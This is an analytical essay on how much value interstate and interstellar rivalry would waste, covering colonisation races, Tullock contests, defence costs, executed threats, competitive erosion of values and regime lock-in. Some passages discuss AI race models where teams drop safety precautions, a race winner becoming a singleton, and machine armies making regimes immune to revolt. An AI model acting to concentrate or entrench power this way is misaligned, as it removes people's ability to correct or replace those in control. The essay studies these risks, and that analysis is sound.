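Technology has already changed the mix of people and money that militaries use. Since 2008, the number of people in the armed forces has fallen from 638 to 518 per 100,000, while military spending has grown. If machines do all the fighting, wars may kill few people directly, and the value assigned to a life would matter less to the calculation. But the historical record doesn't show what share of its industry a civilisation would divert to weapons if it no longer needed soldiers.

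The worst wars are also too rare to measure well. If wars on the scale of the two world wars came at random, once every fifty years on average, a 49-year period like Coe and Dalton's would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none. Larger wars could be rarer and still account for most of the average cost. A war that halved output for a century and happened once every thousand years would add five percentage points to conflict waste, but the twentieth century would probably contain no sign of it, and nobody's records could include a war that ended civilisation.

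States have also spent very little of their military budgets since 1900 on claiming empty territory, because they had already claimed nearly all the habitable land on Earth by then.

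## What rivalry in space would waste

Nobody has yet claimed anything beyond the solar system, so the powers in a divided civilisation could race each other for star systems. Each would also have to guard the systems it held.

Estimates of the total waste range from a few per cent of resources or less to nearly all of them. Most of the disagreement is about the race to claim new systems. If colonists burn up each new system to reach the next one, little may be left by the end, but if they can reach everything from home, they need almost none of the resources for fuel. Guarding takes a lot of resources if every system needs its own defences, and far fewer if only the borders do.

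Suppose the race uses up a share *a* of all resources, and guarding takes a share *g* of what remains. Conflict waste is then *w* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*). If the race uses up 20 per cent and guarding takes five per cent of the rest, conflict waste is 24 per cent.

### Hanson's wildfire

The best-known argument that a race to colonise space would be very wasteful is in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson treats space as empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A ship that can found a colony, called a seed, lands at an oasis and starts to grow. The colony later uses the resources it has gathered to launch more seeds, each of which flies well past the nearest stars before landing.

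Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in oases that no one has reached, since ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light are hard to police. He also assumes that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and ignores the cost of defending it. In his model, technology has stopped improving. Colonies differ in what they want, or their wants can drift, and each can act on its own. He also assumes that the process has gone on long enough that selection determines who is at the front.

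Ten seeds from each colony at the front might survive to found new colonies. If one colony launched its seeds earlier or made them faster, and only five survived as a result, its descendants would still multiply. They would also pull ahead of everyone else and become the new front. Some of them could then trade survivors for speed again. This stops only when an average of one seed per colony survives, because a lineage with fewer survivors would die out. By then the colonies at the front are putting all their resources into speed.

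Colonists also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a certain flight, one in a million survives when the seeds are twice as tough, and one in a thousand when they are four times as tough. Colonists would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into a seed twice as tough as a plain one.

Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into "charcoal and ash" and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever supports fast growth, such as asteroids with a good mix of elements and plenty of sunlight. The trunks might include most starlight and most of the mass of the stars, because projects to collect them take too long to yield a return. Hanson wanted to explain how such a wave could already have passed through our part of the galaxy and left a sky full of unused resources. In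 a survey he cites of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, matter near each star intercepts less than one per cent of its light.

The model is therefore weaker evidence for near-total waste than the paper's title suggests. The Sun holds over 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, so burning every planet and asteroid could still leave nearly all the matter. The rest of the loss occurs because nobody stays to use what is left. In the model, people who fall behind keep the preferences of their ancestors at the front, and they hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts.

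More patient colonists might follow and use the matter that the first wave left behind. Hanson admits that he has not properly modelled slower waves of people with different preferences, but he calculates that a second wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume that the first did. If patient colonists inherited that half with most of its matter intact, the race would waste roughly half the endowment, or less if those colonists could travel faster.

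Colonists who want to conserve resources could also race at the front. A probe can carry an almost weightless instruction to stop and build something worthwhile once there is nowhere further to go. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so values need not drift as they do in living things.

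The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so colonists at the last oases have no reason to burn them to travel further. In a sphere with evenly spread oases, if each flight covers a tenth of the radius, the outermost shell reached by the last flights holds 27 per cent of the oases. If each flight covers half the radius, that share rises to 87.5 per cent. When filling the reachable universe takes fewer generations, each generation has less to burn and selection has less time to favour the reckless.

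Selection also occurs only if colonies act separately. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the mix of gleeful exploiters and careful stewards among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Reaching everything from home

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, largely because he assumes probes that fly much further. He and a colleague had earlier described how a civilisation could send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy.

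If a group turns a share *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. When *f* is 27 per cent, they reach about 96 per cent of light speed. At that speed, the mass of one solar system is enough to send more than five million kilograms of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, so the whole race would use up one star system in 10²².

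Forethought estimates that small spacecraft would need even less energy. A few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send one to each star system in the Milky Way and each galaxy beyond it.

Travelling faster takes more matter, but the amount remains small compared with the endowment. At the highest speed Sandberg considers, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start producing new particles around the ship. To reach that speed, colonists would have to harvest a region 464 times as wide as the one they would need for 87 per cent of light speed. The larger region would hold a hundred million times as much matter, but that is still about one part in 10¹⁴ of the endowment.

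A race between unequal groups may not last long either. If everyone can see what everyone else is doing, the richer group can send slightly faster probes to every target the poorer group chooses, so it wins everywhere. Launching early doesn't help the poorer group much. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so it is worth waiting for better engines. The poorer group's best hope is to launch in secret or to choose its targets unpredictably.

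An important exception arises when two rivals' probes already travel as fast as dust and radiation safely allow. Neither rival can then win by building a faster probe, but each can send more probes in case the other's fail. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets and accepts that they could use up any amount of resources.

Sandberg also warns that colonists who lose contact before agreeing on good rules could waste a great deal. A civilisation might get far more computing out of the same energy in the distant future, when the universe is colder. He cites earlier work, which he co-wrote, for the claim that using resources too early can reduce the computing they yield by a factor of 10³⁰. If that figure is even roughly right, a power that consumed its stars at once, for fear that a rival would take them, would lose nearly all the computing they could have provided, even if no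 war took place.

### Ships that refuel on the way

Direct flights use few resources only if nobody has a better method. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one that might be better for the colonists and much worse for everyone else. In Sandberg's earlier scheme, a probe does nothing for most of its journey, then lands in a galaxy, copies itself, and sends the copies to the other stars. The post proposes a probe that gathers matter and copies itself while it is still moving. The copies spread into a cone and arrive all over the galaxy at about the same time.

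The difference could decide who owns the galaxy. An ordinary probe that landed at one edge of the Milky Way would need at least 100,000 years to spread to the other. The author calculates that ships of the new kind, travelling at the same speed, could leave home ten thousand years later and still take most of a galaxy that size.

These ships are wasteful because the matter they collect is standing still. To use it, the crew must bring it up to their own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The faster they go, the more matter they need for each unit of useful energy, and the harder it becomes for anyone behind them to use what they threw away. The author expects a large proportion of the reachable resources, perhaps most, to be used as rocket fuel. The people on board would gain little from this, since little time would pass for them at such speeds and they would spend it working out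 how to go faster.

One commenter doubted that the extra speed would be worth the energy. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram and cuts the travel time by less than one per cent. A detour of one per cent to pick up fuel would cancel the gain. But over a billion light-years, the faster ship would arrive about nine million years earlier, enough time to claim a galaxy. The author replied that crews could stop rarely enough to keep a high average speed, and might find enough dust and dark matter along a straight path. Nobody has shown that a ship could do this, so the post describes a possible disaster but gives little idea of how likely it is.

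Another commenter concluded that a singleton should form before anyone develops powerful space technology. The author disliked the concept of a singleton and thought that an exact account of how the waste happens would show which kind of coordination could prevent it. The author added that a coordinated civilisation wouldn't necessarily choose the efficient method anyway. The author also saw the line between one agent and many as mostly a matter of how we picture a system, since even a single human mind coordinates its parts imperfectly.

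The commenter then suggested defining a singleton as any future in which such waste doesn't happen. That makes it true by definition that only a singleton can prevent the waste, and even a treaty between independent powers that stopped the race would count as a singleton. Bostrom's definition is stricter, and the post doesn't show that stopping a race for fuel requires a singleton in his sense.

### How much rivals would spend to win

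Economists often model contests like these with a formula from Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each chooses how much to spend. A rival who spends *x* wins with probability *x*ʳ divided by the sum of all the rivals' amounts, each raised to the power *r*.

The number *r* measures how strongly extra effort affects who wins. If one of two rivals puts in twice as much effort as the other, the odds in its favour are 2ʳ to 1. With *r* at 0.1, it wins about 52 per cent of the time. With *r* at 1, it wins two times in three, as in a raffle where it held twice as many tickets. With *r* at 2, it wins four times in five.

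Each rival keeps spending until one more unit adds no more to its expected winnings than it costs. When all of them spend *x*, an extra unit raises a rival's chance of winning by *r*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*). Multiplying this by *V* and setting the result equal to 1 gives *x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Since there are *n* rivals, together they spend

*r*(*n* − 1)/*n*

of the prize.

| Decisiveness (*r*) | Two rivals | Five rivals | Ten rivals |
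|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The result holds for *r* above zero and no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. At the upper limit, the rivals' total spending equals the value of the prize. If *r* were higher, each rival would expect to lose money by spending the amount in the formula, so they would have to vary their spending at random. Their total spending would still not exceed the value of the prize on average, though it could in a single contest.

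In space, *r* depends on what decides who gets there first. If one rival starts closer to a star, or if chance collisions with dust stop most probes, extra spending makes little difference and *r* is low. If everyone travels at the same top speed and sends as many probes as possible, the race is Sandberg's lottery, with *r* at about 1. If a tiny advantage in speed decides who wins, *r* is very high.

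Rivals also spend less when they are unequal, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one doesn't need to try very hard. With *r* at 1 and two rivals, total spending falls from 50 to about 17 per cent of the prize if one has to spend ten times as much as the other for the same effort.

The formula also assumes that rivals have as much to spend as they are willing to spend, which isn't true at the start of a race from the solar system. Ten groups sharing one star system might each be willing to spend nine per cent of the reachable universe, but if they use up everything they have, they waste only one star system in 10²². They can waste as much as the table shows only if winners keep spending what they win on the next contest, as Hanson's colonists do. The number of generations therefore matters more than how eager the rivals are at the start.

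How much is wasted also depends on what the rivals value. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson, 2022) found that if contestants value each extra gain less than the last, large prizes can attract proportionally less spending than small ones. A faction that would be content with one galaxy has little reason to use up half of it for a chance at a second. But Hanson's selection effect works against such factions, because those that want more will have more descendants at the front.

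### The cost of standing guard

After the race, each power has to protect what it holds. The resources this takes depend mainly on how hard it is to capture a defended star system.

Sandberg assumes that claimed systems are safe, partly because owners who can convert matter into energy could carry out a threat to destroy the matter an attacker hopes to seize. This deters anyone who wants the matter, but not someone who only wants the owner gone, because carrying out the threat would give them what they want.

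In a talk for 80,000 Hours based on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, Wiblin says he thinks the defender would have a large advantage in a war between galaxies. He imagines two civilisations 2.5 million light-years apart, each using the energy of its whole galaxy and with nothing useful left to invent. The attacker could combine the light of many stars into a laser that would blow up a planet almost at once, and nobody would see it coming. But by the time the beam arrived, the information used to aim it would be five million years old. The attacker could predict where stars would be, but anything that had moved at random could be almost anywhere.

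A heavy projectile could steer towards a moving target, but even at 90 per cent of light speed it would give a defender who saw the launch more than 250,000 years to prepare. A small push from a laser would be enough to send it past the target. Invaders who wanted to land would have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that mature civilisations would be so hard to dislodge that war would probably waste few of the universe's resources in the long run.

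Rivals within one galaxy would have much less warning of an attack. If they were ten light-years apart, a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive about 13 months after the light from its launch. At 99 per cent the warning would shrink to about five weeks, and at 99.9 per cent to less than four days. Wiblin says the defender's advantage grows with distance, so his conclusion is weakest for close neighbours.

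Moving targets would still be hard to hit with a laser. Light takes 20 years to travel ten light-years and back, and in that time a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second could end up anywhere within about 630 million kilometres of where the attacker expected it. The attacker would have trillions of places to aim a beam 600 kilometres wide. A planet or a shell of solar collectors around a star can't dodge like this.

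Safety could therefore require giving up some of the most efficient ways of using a star. Wiblin recommends taking the hydrogen out of stars and sharing it among billions of habitats on shifting orbits, which he says is somewhat less energy-efficient. That loss belongs in *g* along with sensors and weapons. If scattering everything reduces output by ten per cent, *g* is at least ten per cent, even if nobody ever attacks. A unified civilisation might still scatter its habitats if it feared aliens, in which case unity wouldn't prevent this loss.

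An attacker could also hide weapons between the stars and launch them from there, leaving the victim with little warning and no idea whom to blame. Wiblin suggests keeping a hidden force that could strike back after a surprise attack. This would deter a rival only if the rival expected to be identified, and identifying the attacker may be difficult when many powers are in range. Each generation would also have to maintain this force, even if no one ever used it.

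Messages may be more dangerous than projectiles. *Space settlement and the time of perils* raises the possibility that information could harm a settlement that is invulnerable to physical attack. Distance doesn't protect people from a harmful program they download themselves. The same essay mentions a more hopeful theory that barriers such as the Amazon may have kept South American states from fighting, partly by giving them fewer reasons to fight. Settlements that don't trade or share a border might also have little to fight about.

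If defence works well enough, only systems near a border need heavy guarding. If a power holds a sphere of space with radius *R* and guards everything within a distance *D* of the edge, the guarded share is 1 − (1 − *D*/*R*)³, or roughly 3*D*/*R* when the sphere is large. At the density Sandberg uses, four thousand star systems fill a sphere about 62 light-years in radius. Guarding the outer ten light-years would cover 41 per cent of them. If those guarded systems spend 30 per cent of their resources on defence, *g* is about 12 per cent. For a power with four million systems, in a sphere ten times as wide, the same zone would contain only five per cent of systems, and *g* would be about 1.4 per cent.

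Dividing the same space among more powers therefore increases the resources needed to guard it. With eight times as many powers, each territory would have half the radius and nearly twice the share of its systems near a border. The calculation fails if attackers can get past the border. Fast projectiles could fly through to targets in the interior, and Wiblin thinks defenders would have to watch their whole galaxy for small self-copying machines that had slipped in. If every system needed the full defences, *g* would be 30 per cent however large the territory was.

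### A conditional range

Nobody has measured any of this, because there has never been a race or a war between star systems. The value of *r* in such a race is a guess, and we can only say what *w* would be under stated conditions.

| Conditions | Race (*a*) | Guarding (*g*) | Conflict waste (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap direct flights or agreed claims; large territories with guarded borders | about 0 | 1% | about 1% |
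| Two rivals, effort hardly matters (*r* = 0.1); large territories | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Five rivals, effort matters somewhat (*r* = 0.5); small territories | 40% | 12% | 47% |
| Ten rivals, a pure lottery (*r* = 1) at every stage; small territories | 90% | 12% | 91% |

The lower two rows apply only if winners keep burning what they have won for many generations. Long flights, a limit to the reachable universe and colonists who can stick to a plan all make this less likely, so a figure below ten per cent seems more plausible than one above fifty. The high figures aren't absurd, though, because colonists might find that short hops are safer than long ones or that ships can refuel in flight. Either discovery would remove most of the reasons to expect the race to waste little. None of the rows includes the loss from using up resources too early, which could be larger than all the others.

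Agreed property rights could prevent the race without full unification. The powers would have to settle who may claim what and build the rules into their probes before launch, since nobody could catch a probe that broke them later. A unified order would face the same difficulty with its own colonists once they were out of reach. If independent powers could make such an agreement hold, unification should get credit only for preventing the waste that remained, which is about one per cent in the first row of the table.

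## Losses from rivalry that go beyond spending

So far, conflict waste has meant what rivals spend or destroy while civilisation carries on. But rivals could also lose nearly everything without spending much. A war could kill everyone, one power could carry out a terrible threat against another, or competition could gradually eliminate every group that cares about anything besides growth and weapons. If any of these is likely enough, a divided order could be the worse choice even if it wastes only a few per cent of its resources.

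### War that ends civilisation

The timing of a war matters more here than its size. Once people have settled many stars, Earth would be a negligible share of the endowment to lose. But if a war kills everyone before anyone has settled elsewhere, humanity loses all 10²² star systems, even though the war damages only one planet.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, follows the political scientist James Fearon in treating war as a failed bargain. If two states agree that the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, they could divide what they are disputing in that proportion and avoid the fighting. They may fail to do this because neither can prove its strength without giving away military secrets, or because the favoured state can't promise not to demand more once its 60 per cent has made it stronger.

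Such promises are hardest to believe when one side is about to become permanently superior. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous, partly because it would raise the risk of war between great powers. It assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. A state that fears losing the race therefore has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. But a race for decisive advantage is also a race to become the single top authority, so part of this danger comes from pursuing unity through competition. It lowers the chance of surviving the transition to a unified order as well as the chance of surviving under a divided one.

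One reply is that rivals will have too much to lose by fighting. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that when resources are about to expand enormously, the possible losses from conflict could easily outweigh the gain from taking a grossly unequal share. Assadi quotes a similar argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that prosperity makes a neighbour more worth robbing but also makes people more satisfied with what they have, and that the second effect seems to be stronger. Assadi points out that this depends on present human psychology, which may change. For example, a ruler who valued resources linearly would want a second galaxy as much as the first.

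Spreading to other stars would protect civilisation if no single attack could reach everyone. If a war gave each of 100 settlements an independent 90 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all of them would be about 1 in 38,000. But self-copying machines or a harmful program could spread from one settlement to the next, and each additional power would be another that might release them.

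A 0.1 per cent risk of a fatal war per century adds up to about one per cent if it ends after ten centuries, when settlements can survive alone. If the risk continues for a million years, the chance of survival is less than 1 in 20,000.

Distance also makes peace harder to negotiate, since even close neighbours would wait years for each reply. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers how the speed of light limits negotiation and whether the parties could reach a compromise before spreading. If ordinary weapons are the main danger, the riskiest period is probably before distant settlements can support themselves, so a unified order that formed later would come too late to prevent most of the risk.

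### Executed threats

A threat can do great damage even if carrying it out takes few resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, she spends his resources on things he doesn't value. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

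An *executed threat* is harm that one party carries out because another refused to give in. For a threat to work, the commitment to carry it out has to be believable. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that groups could modify themselves, or bind themselves in some other way, to produce things that other groups regard as bad unless those groups meet their demands.

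In Forethought's example, carrying out threats uses one per cent of all resources. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as another unit can do good, even the worst possible threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points, one because those resources do no good and one because they do harm. If harm counts 100 times as much as good, the loss is 101 points and the future is worse than an empty universe.

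If carrying out threats uses a share *t* of resources and bads weigh *b* times as much as goods, the loss is *t*(1 + *b*). If *b* is 10, using about nine per cent of resources on executed threats would cancel all the value in the rest. If *b* is 100, slightly less than one per cent would be enough.

Bads might weigh more than goods because preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or because terrible experiences take fewer resources to produce than equally wonderful ones. It might also be that the total value of goods has a limit, the total disvalue of bads has none, and the two are added up separately. Extra happiness would then stop offsetting suffering once goods reached their limit. If bads have a limit too, and it is equal in size, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a civilisation where threats are carried out to reach both limits, which would make its future worth nothing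 at best.

Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit may therefore care little about a military budget that takes ten per cent of resources, but a lot about threats that use one per cent. They can worry less about such threats only if they add goods and bads together and don't give bads much extra weight.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how likely threats are to be carried out. They say they haven't looked into the subject in much depth and that there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. There are some reasons to expect that few threats would be carried out. A threat that works doesn't have to be, and threatening a power that is certain never to give in gains nothing. Forethought cites Tobias Baumann's proposal for *surrogate goals*, in which a potential victim adopts an extra, harmless concern so that anyone making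 threats will target it instead of something that matters.

Extortion can move resources to people with worse values, even if nobody carries out a threat. Those with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own to people with fewer scruples.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal order would reliably prevent value-destroying threats. Existing laws forbid blackmail and extortion, and many treat a threat of violence as a crime in itself. Yet no legal system has drawn a line that rules out every value-destroying threat, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. Some factions might also reject a system that prevented such threats, and the system might not last.

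This doubt applies to some unified orders too. A world authority that banned only war and theft might let a faction build something horrible on its own territory and demand payment to stop. A dictatorship with one set of values might prevent such threats, but it would be the most likely to fix the wrong values. Only the threats that unification would remove should count in its favour.

### How competition could wear away values

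Competition can also take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away or take up farming, or they died.

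Bostrom applied the same idea to our descendants in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Beings that spend time on friendship, play and art might lose to others that only work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. Trade and research might then continue with nobody to enjoy the results. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent outcomes like these.

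According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?" whether anyone could compete with "Locusts", who want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible.

This is a problem because small differences in growth rate compound. A power that starts with one star system has to double its holdings about 73 times to reach 10²² systems. Suppose a rival also starts with one system but spends some of its income on art and leisure, and so doubles nine-tenths as often. When the first power reaches 10²² systems, the rival has doubled about 66 times and holds less than one per cent of their combined territory.

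But this may exaggerate what happens in space, where distance limits how fast anyone can grow. If two powers expand in different directions and one moves nine-tenths as fast as the other, the slower one claims about 73 per cent as much volume as the faster. It ends up with 42 per cent of the total instead of less than one per cent. Selection would then be strong only if rivals kept fighting over territory or if growth mattered a lot after settlement.

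Recent history may make selection look weaker than it is. Many countries keep customs and laws that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi suggests they can partly because technology changes before the most competitive practices can take over. If technology eventually stops improving, selection could operate under the same conditions for a very long time.

He doesn't estimate the probability of an evolutionary future, but he gives a way to find its lower limit. World government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence could each prevent such a future. If all three are absent, he finds it hard to see how it could be avoided. A divided order has no world government by definition. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that coordination fails, and a 40 per cent chance that defence is too weak if it does, should therefore expect an evolutionary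 future in at least 20 per cent of divided worlds.

Assadi leaves open how much value such a future would lose, and notes that competition also produced many good things in today's world. If the loss in the example averaged half of all value, the expected loss would be ten per cent.

Strong defences let a power spend its income on whatever it likes, because nobody can conquer it. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, whose way of life was safe from farmers until the farmers had ships good enough to reach the islands. A group could compete hard at first and turn to its real aims once it was safe. This depends on defence having the advantage over attack, though, which would protect terrible values just as well.

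*Coordination between rivals.* In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing without any outside authority. They limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot along each day and checked compliance themselves. Star-faring powers would find it harder to check on each other. Some writers expect them to build machines that enforce treaties, but each side would have to trust the design. The winner of a programming contest about nuclear disarmament wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but could misidentify an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

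The number of rivals may matter too. At the workshop where Carlsmith spoke, Morgan MacInnes drew on work with Allan Dafoe to argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two states can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

Colonists in Hanson's race could carry instructions to build something worthwhile at the end, and a power competing with Locusts could do the same. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading. If that is right, competitors with good values need not lose ground, provided they can wait to act on those values.

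This reply is convincing if good values don't put a power at a disadvantage during the race, but weaker if they forbid something useful. If workers who live in fear produce more than happy ones, a power that refuses to create frightened workers will fall behind, however patient it is. It could keep up only by creating such workers itself, and they would already have suffered by the time it won.

### Does rivalry lose more than 90 per cent?

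In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (June 2026) asked readers of an online forum whether competition in "multipolar worlds", where power is divided, would destroy more than 90 per cent of the value that would otherwise survive. One commenter strongly agreed, while another objected that bad outcomes are possible but not inevitable. A third, Ozzie Gooen, thought that halfway-reasonable rivals could have AIs negotiate for them. He did expect people to lose 90 per cent of the value compared with his own ideal, but because of their values rather than the number of powers.

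Another commenter, Paolo Bova, defended the claim by citing five models of technology races. He wrote that most such models suggest rivals compete away most future value "at least in the worst cases". This is weaker than the poll's statement, and the models support only the weaker version.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fastest team wins, and its level of precaution determines the chance of disaster. The result depends on how much skill varies between teams, compared with the speed a team gains by dropping all its precautions. The table covers the case where no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

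| Range of skill ÷ gain from dropping all precautions | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% |

The risk therefore reaches 90 per cent only if skill matters much less than recklessness. The risk also falls if the teams mind a rival's success less. If they mind it half as much, the 50 per cent in the middle row becomes zero.

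*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that racing makes the players worse off only in a middle range of risk. Suppose that ignoring safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, all the players do better by rushing. If it is above 78 per cent, they learn to be careful. Between those figures, they rush even though they would be better off being careful. At 78 per cent, rushing earns them about a third of what care would have, rather than 22 per cent, because they get the prize sooner when they avoid disaster.

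That calculation is about the players' own rewards. If the disaster ended civilisation, finishing a few years earlier would be worth almost nothing on a cosmic scale, so the loss would be the full 78 per cent. Players in this model would accept a risk above 90 per cent only if rushing made them more than 3.3 times as fast.

The other models' findings are also limited in scope. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The fifth model, by Jensen and colleagues, is about the price of computing power and subsidies for safety.

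Newer papers disagree about whether greater danger makes rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to wait or go ahead, because it appears identically in every player's payoff and cancels out. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) similarly predicts a lot of recklessness when a technology might "blow up" but gives its owner a strong competitive advantage. By contrast, in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where the leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, perpetual racing can persist when the risk is low but not when it is high.

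Low risk might be the worse case over a long enough period. If a race continued with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year, the total risk would pass 90 per cent after about 2,300 years. The firms in the model don't slow down, because they discount distant profits. This argument is probably the best support for the 90 per cent claim in any of these models, but it requires a race that never ends and safety measures that never catch up.

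*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies. They have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when they race, and a 4.1 per cent chance when a common rule sets the share of computing power that each may put into research. Racing therefore cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95.9 to 25 per cent, a loss of about 74 per cent. But the 75 per cent is an assumption taken from someone else's scenario, so the model isn't evidence that the danger is that high.

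All of this work is about developing a dangerous technology, which might take a few years or decades. The winner of the race could then become a singleton, so a disaster during the race may be as much a risk of unifying as of staying divided. None of the models estimates how much value independent powers would lose over the following billions of years.

### Where these losses enter the formula

The term *w* includes partial losses, such as a war that permanently ruins a tenth of all star systems and leaves the rest. A war that kills everyone instead lowers *d*, the chance of survival under a divided order.

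Executed threats and the erosion of values need a term of their own. Let *x* be the expected share of value that a divided order loses in these ways, beyond what a unified order would lose to them. Unification is then better when

*u*(1 − *k*)(1 − *pL*) > *d*(1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

Suppose that conflict waste is three per cent and unity costs nothing. Staying divided adds a five per cent risk of a fatal war and a ten per cent chance that competition destroys 90 per cent of value, so *x*, the expected loss from competition, is nine per cent. The tolerable risk of lock-in, *pL*, then rises from three per cent to about 16 per cent. If *x* were 90 per cent and there were no extra risk of war, unification would be worth a lock-in risk of up to about 90 per cent. If *x* were above 100 per cent, the divided future would be worse than an empty universe, and improving its chance of survival would make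 things worse.

Putting all these losses into *w* would mislead anyone whose values have diminishing returns to resources. Someone who thinks a small share of resources is enough to achieve most of the possible value has little reason to worry about waste, but they still lose everything if a war kills everyone, and nearly everything if the survivors no longer want anything worth having.

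## How a unified order could make its values permanent

The losses from rivalry count in favour of unification. The main consideration against it is *p*, the extra probability that flawed values become permanent. *p* depends on whether any government could keep its values for millions or billions of years, and on how often rivals would prevent that.

No government has yet come close to making its values permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years, which is long for a totalitarian regime.

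### Why past regimes ended

According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes have fallen to some mix of foreign enemies, resistance at home and the death or departure of a leader. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) adds new technology to the list, because it can change what a whole society values. Farming led people to live close together in large groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism.

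It is less clear how much rulers' deaths matter. Writing for Econlib in 2005, Caplan called succession "the key to longevity" for totalitarian states. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

But most dictators' deaths change little at first. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent when leaders left in other ways, such as through coups or civil wars. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor write in Good Authority that coups occurred in 6 per cent of cases in the year of a leader's death, and in 32 per cent when leaders left in other ways. Finnveden and colleagues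 also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

These findings are compatible with Caplan's if a regime can survive while its aims change. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2004) found that economic growth tends to shift when a leader dies in office, particularly in autocracies, where it seems to improve. Lock-in requires a regime's aims to persist, so a leader's death may be a bigger obstacle to it than the survival figures suggest.

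Rebels usually need soldiers and police to help them, or at least to stand aside. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, argue that autocracies increasingly fall to popular protest, while coups remove a smaller share of leaders. Protests and coups would both probably fail if the army consisted of loyal machines. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that strikes would have no effect once machines did all the work, because people would have no useful labour to withhold.

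### How AI could preserve a set of values

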